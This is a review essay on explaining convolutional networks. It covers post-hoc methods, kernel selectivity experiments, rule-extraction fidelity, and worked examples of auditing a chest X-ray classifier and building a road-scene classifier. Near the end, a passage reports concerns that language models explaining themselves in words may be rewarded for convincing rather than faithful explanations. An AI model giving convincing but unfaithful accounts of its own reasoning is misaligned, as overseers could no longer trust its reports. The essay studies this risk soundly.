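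Rudin discusses a case in which Zech and colleagues found that their network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, this would never have gone unnoticed. Including explained black boxes concedes that post-hoc methods can reveal such problems, and the grey kernel in the COVID-19 rules supports this. The claim about interpretable models is too optimistic, because ProtoPNet learned to use traces of image compression while its explanations showed matching bird parts.

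Madsen and colleagues are just as critical of post-hoc methods, which researchers keep proposing and then debunking. One of their examples is probing, which looks for properties such as parts of speech in a language model's activations. Later tests found equally strong correlations in untrained models. Researchers could test kernel names the same way. If a labelling algorithm gives equally convincing names to the kernels of a network with random weights, its names for the trained network are poor evidence of what training produced.

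### Patterns nobody has a word for

Townsend and colleagues give a different reason to leave training alone. They warn that training kernels to have chosen meanings narrows the search, so the network may miss patterns that people don't already know. They suggest that a kernel like TreesMisc may stand for a new concept that needs a new word. But they think a network designed or trained to be explainable may be preferable if a doctor has to justify decisions to others.

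Methods differ in how much they narrow the search. A concept bottleneck allows only the concepts on its list, provided no other information leaks through. The interpretable CNN has no such list but cannot represent textures. The binarising loss restricts which classes a kernel responds to, but not which features.

Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might also find it. This is plausible when the model's form can express the pattern, but a bottleneck that lacks the right concept cannot express it. Neither side has tested the disagreement directly. TreesMisc is weak evidence for a new concept because it may be only a mixture.

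One way to test whether a kernel reflects a real regularity is to retrain the network from different random starting weights. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained transformers. They suggest that neurons dominated by one feature tend to recur, while neurons that respond to a mixture of features differ from network to network. If a kernel like TreesMisc kept reappearing and responding to the same images, it would more likely reflect a real regularity.

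Dravid and colleagues also found that the number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a model would have about three to five times as many shared ones, so their proportion would fall by at least half. The shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. If CNNs behave similarly, a larger network would have more kernels that people can name, but also many more that they can't.

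### What happens when kernels become more or less selective

Class-specific kernels offer the most direct evidence on what constraining the kernels costs. In their selectivity experiments, Leavitt and Morcos used the loss

Loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards kernels that respond mainly to one class, and a negative α penalises them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

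For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12, yet accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. At +5, accuracy fell to about 25%. A version of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when its kernels became a tenth as selective.

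Rewarding selectivity also left some kernels in ResNet-20 permanently inactive, but they do not fully explain its loss of accuracy. Accuracy still fell when Leavitt and Morcos changed the activation function to keep kernels from becoming permanently inactive.

The selectivity might also have moved from single kernels to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted combinations. In general, these became less selective too, but in the last two convolutional layers they hardly changed. The layers near a network's output can therefore keep strong information about the classes even when few single kernels carry it. This is a problem for rule extraction because it needs single kernels as atoms.

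The large gain from lower selectivity also seems to come mostly from earlier layers. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet-18 gained less than half a point and ResNet-20 became less accurate. Rewarding selectivity in those layers immediately reduced the accuracy of both.

Liang and colleagues got better results by adding class gates to the last convolutional layer. On six Pascal animals, accuracy was 85.2% with the gates and 84.5% without them. On ImageNet, where 1,000 classes shared 512 kernels, the gates lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.8%. Their method lets classes share kernels and uses the gates only in some rounds of training, which may be why it did less harm than rewarding selectivity in every kernel. A network with class-specific kernels can therefore be accurate when there are few classes, but it can lose accuracy when there are many.

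In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later followed a larger network, ResNet-50, as it learned ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. In the trained network, removing the most selective kernels did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group.

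Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. Doing this from the start seriously reduced accuracy, but starting after the first pass had little effect. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the same layers during the first four passes made the network much worse.

These results favour training class-specific kernels only in the last layers, if at all. Ordinary training produces selective kernels in those layers too, which reduces the concern that rules over class-specific kernels describe an artefact of the special training. But these experiments did not measure whether selective kernels are easier to name or give more faithful rules.

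Selectivity also affects how robust a network is to altered images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found that less selective networks were more robust to natural disturbances but less robust to deliberate attacks. A hospital with several kinds of scanner would probably care more about natural disturbances.

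*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that clearer features may help when some training labels are wrong. The network recognised boathouses best, relying most on a feature that responded only to that class. Jeans were the class it recognised worst, and for them it relied on a feature that responded to several classes. However, jeans may be harder to recognise anyway, since they often appear in photographs of something else.

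### Training a network so that its explanations can be tested

Madsen and colleagues want researchers to look beyond the choice between interpretable designs and post-hoc explanations, and they describe three possibilities.

One approach that Madsen and colleagues describe is to train a network so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful to it. Elite BackProp and the binarising loss, which they don't discuss, both follow this idea because they prepare a network for rule extraction. Madsen and colleagues warn that a second model trained to provide the explanations can learn to pass the answer to the first, though training the two separately can prevent this. The kernel that detects bathrooms instead of toilets has much the same fault, but a single network has no such separation between its kernels and its rules.

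Another reason to train a new network is to make the faithfulness of an explanation easy to measure. Covering an important area of an image should change the prediction, but an ordinary network's prediction may also change because the network wasn't trained on covered images. Training on partly covered images would address this problem, which is the main weakness of the blurring tests in *VisionLogic*, provided that the training used the same kind of covering as the test.

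The last approach is for a model to explain itself in words, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful, and they consider the approach dangerous because people who rate the explanations can reward convincing ones without knowing how the model works.

All three require a suitably trained model. For someone who has to explain an existing network, they come too late.

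### Questions to ask before choosing

The evidence suggests asking these questions in order:

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone explain the deployed network's own decisions? | Yes | Explain that network post hoc, without retraining it |
| | No | Consider a replacement |
| Is retraining possible? | No, but the feature maps are available | Extract rules with a method such as ERIC or NeSyFOLD |
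| | No, and only the outputs are available | Alter images and see how the answers change |
| | Yes | Compare an ordinary network with more readable ones |
| Do part or concept labels exist? | For every training image | Try a concept bottleneck and test it for leakage |
| | Only as separate sets of examples | Try concept whitening |
| | No | Try part training for single objects, or sparse or near-binary kernels for scenes |
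| How many classes are there? | Two or three | Rules are a realistic option |
| | Around ten | Expect larger losses and measure them first |
| | Hundreds | Try a small set of shared features, as in QPM |

Training another network doesn't explain decisions the existing one has already made. According to the survey of methods for language models, this is why post-hoc explanations are valuable in legal proceedings. Boubekki and Clemmensen add that insights from a specially designed network may not apply to the ordinary network it replaces.

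How much fidelity is enough depends on what the rules are for. Fidelity of 85% may be enough for finding suspicious clues, because someone will test each clue anyway. People should use the rules to justify a single decision only if the rules agree with the network on that decision and the atoms have been tested. If the rules themselves make the decisions, their accuracy matters rather than their fidelity.

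Because an average can hide the most important cases, people should also measure fidelity separately on the network's mistakes.

Small test sets add uncertainty. If fidelity measured on 200 images is 85%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. With 10,000 images, the margin is less than one point either way.

### A hospital auditing a purchased classifier

Suppose a hospital has bought a network that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy", and wants to know whether to rely on it. The hospital must explain this network, and the contract doesn't allow retraining.

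The auditors first need access to the feature maps, which the seller may refuse. Without it, they can still cover the word "portable" on some X-rays, cover an equal area elsewhere on the same X-rays, and compare how often each one changes the network's answer. They can also compare the network's accuracy on images from different machines.

If the seller agrees, rule extraction is worth trying because there are only two classes. The auditors extract rules using one set of X-rays and test them on 10,000 others. If fidelity is 85%, the rules disagree with the network on 1,500 X-rays and can't explain its output for those. Suppose the network missed 200 cases of pneumonia and the rules missed only 60 of the same cases. Fidelity on these dangerous mistakes is then 30%, and the auditors shouldn't use the rules to explain them.

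The rules can still suggest what to investigate. If one refers to a kernel that responds to the edges of the image, a radiologist can look at what appears there, and the auditors can cover those areas. If the network depends on the type of machine, editing the rules won't fix the network. The hospital would have to restrict its use, ask the seller for a corrected version or buy something else. It could also ask the seller how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task, as Rudin proposes, without waiting for a law.

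### A team building a new classifier

A team that wants to sort photographs into three kinds of road scene has no earlier decisions to explain, so it has more freedom to choose a method. Part training is a poor fit because the team has no concept labels and road scenes contain many objects and textures. With only three classes, training with the binarising loss and then extracting rules is a good first choice, since the rules have been about as accurate as the network on tasks of this size.

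The team should also train an ordinary CNN for comparison. Suppose that on 10,000 test images, the CNN is right on 9,600 and the rules on 9,500. Their accuracies differ by only one percentage point, but there might be 300 images that only the CNN gets right and 200 that only the rules get right. The team can check whether the 300 have something in common. If they do, it may be a concept worth adding to the more readable model.

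If the rules are accurate enough, they can serve as the classifier. The team still needs to check whether each kernel detects an object or only the class, for example by testing a "building" kernel on images of streets without buildings.

The team also has to decide how much accuracy a shorter rule set is worth. Rudin describes a way to make this explicit, which is to choose the model with the lowest value of

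error rate + λ × size

Suppose one rule set has 30 antecedents and an error rate of 10%, and another has 10 antecedents and an error rate of 15%. Each set's score is its error rate plus λ times its number of antecedents, and lower is better. With λ = 0.01, an antecedent must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The scores are 0.40 and 0.25, so the shorter set is better. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.13 and 0.16, so the longer set is better. The team should choose λ before seeing the results and compare the sets on validation images, so that the test images can still provide a fair check of the chosen set.

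If the same team were classifying 200 bird species, it could instead try a concept bottleneck, since labelled attributes exist for the birds, or QPM if it wanted only a few features to inspect. It would then have to either accept some loss of accuracy or keep the ordinary network and explain it post hoc.
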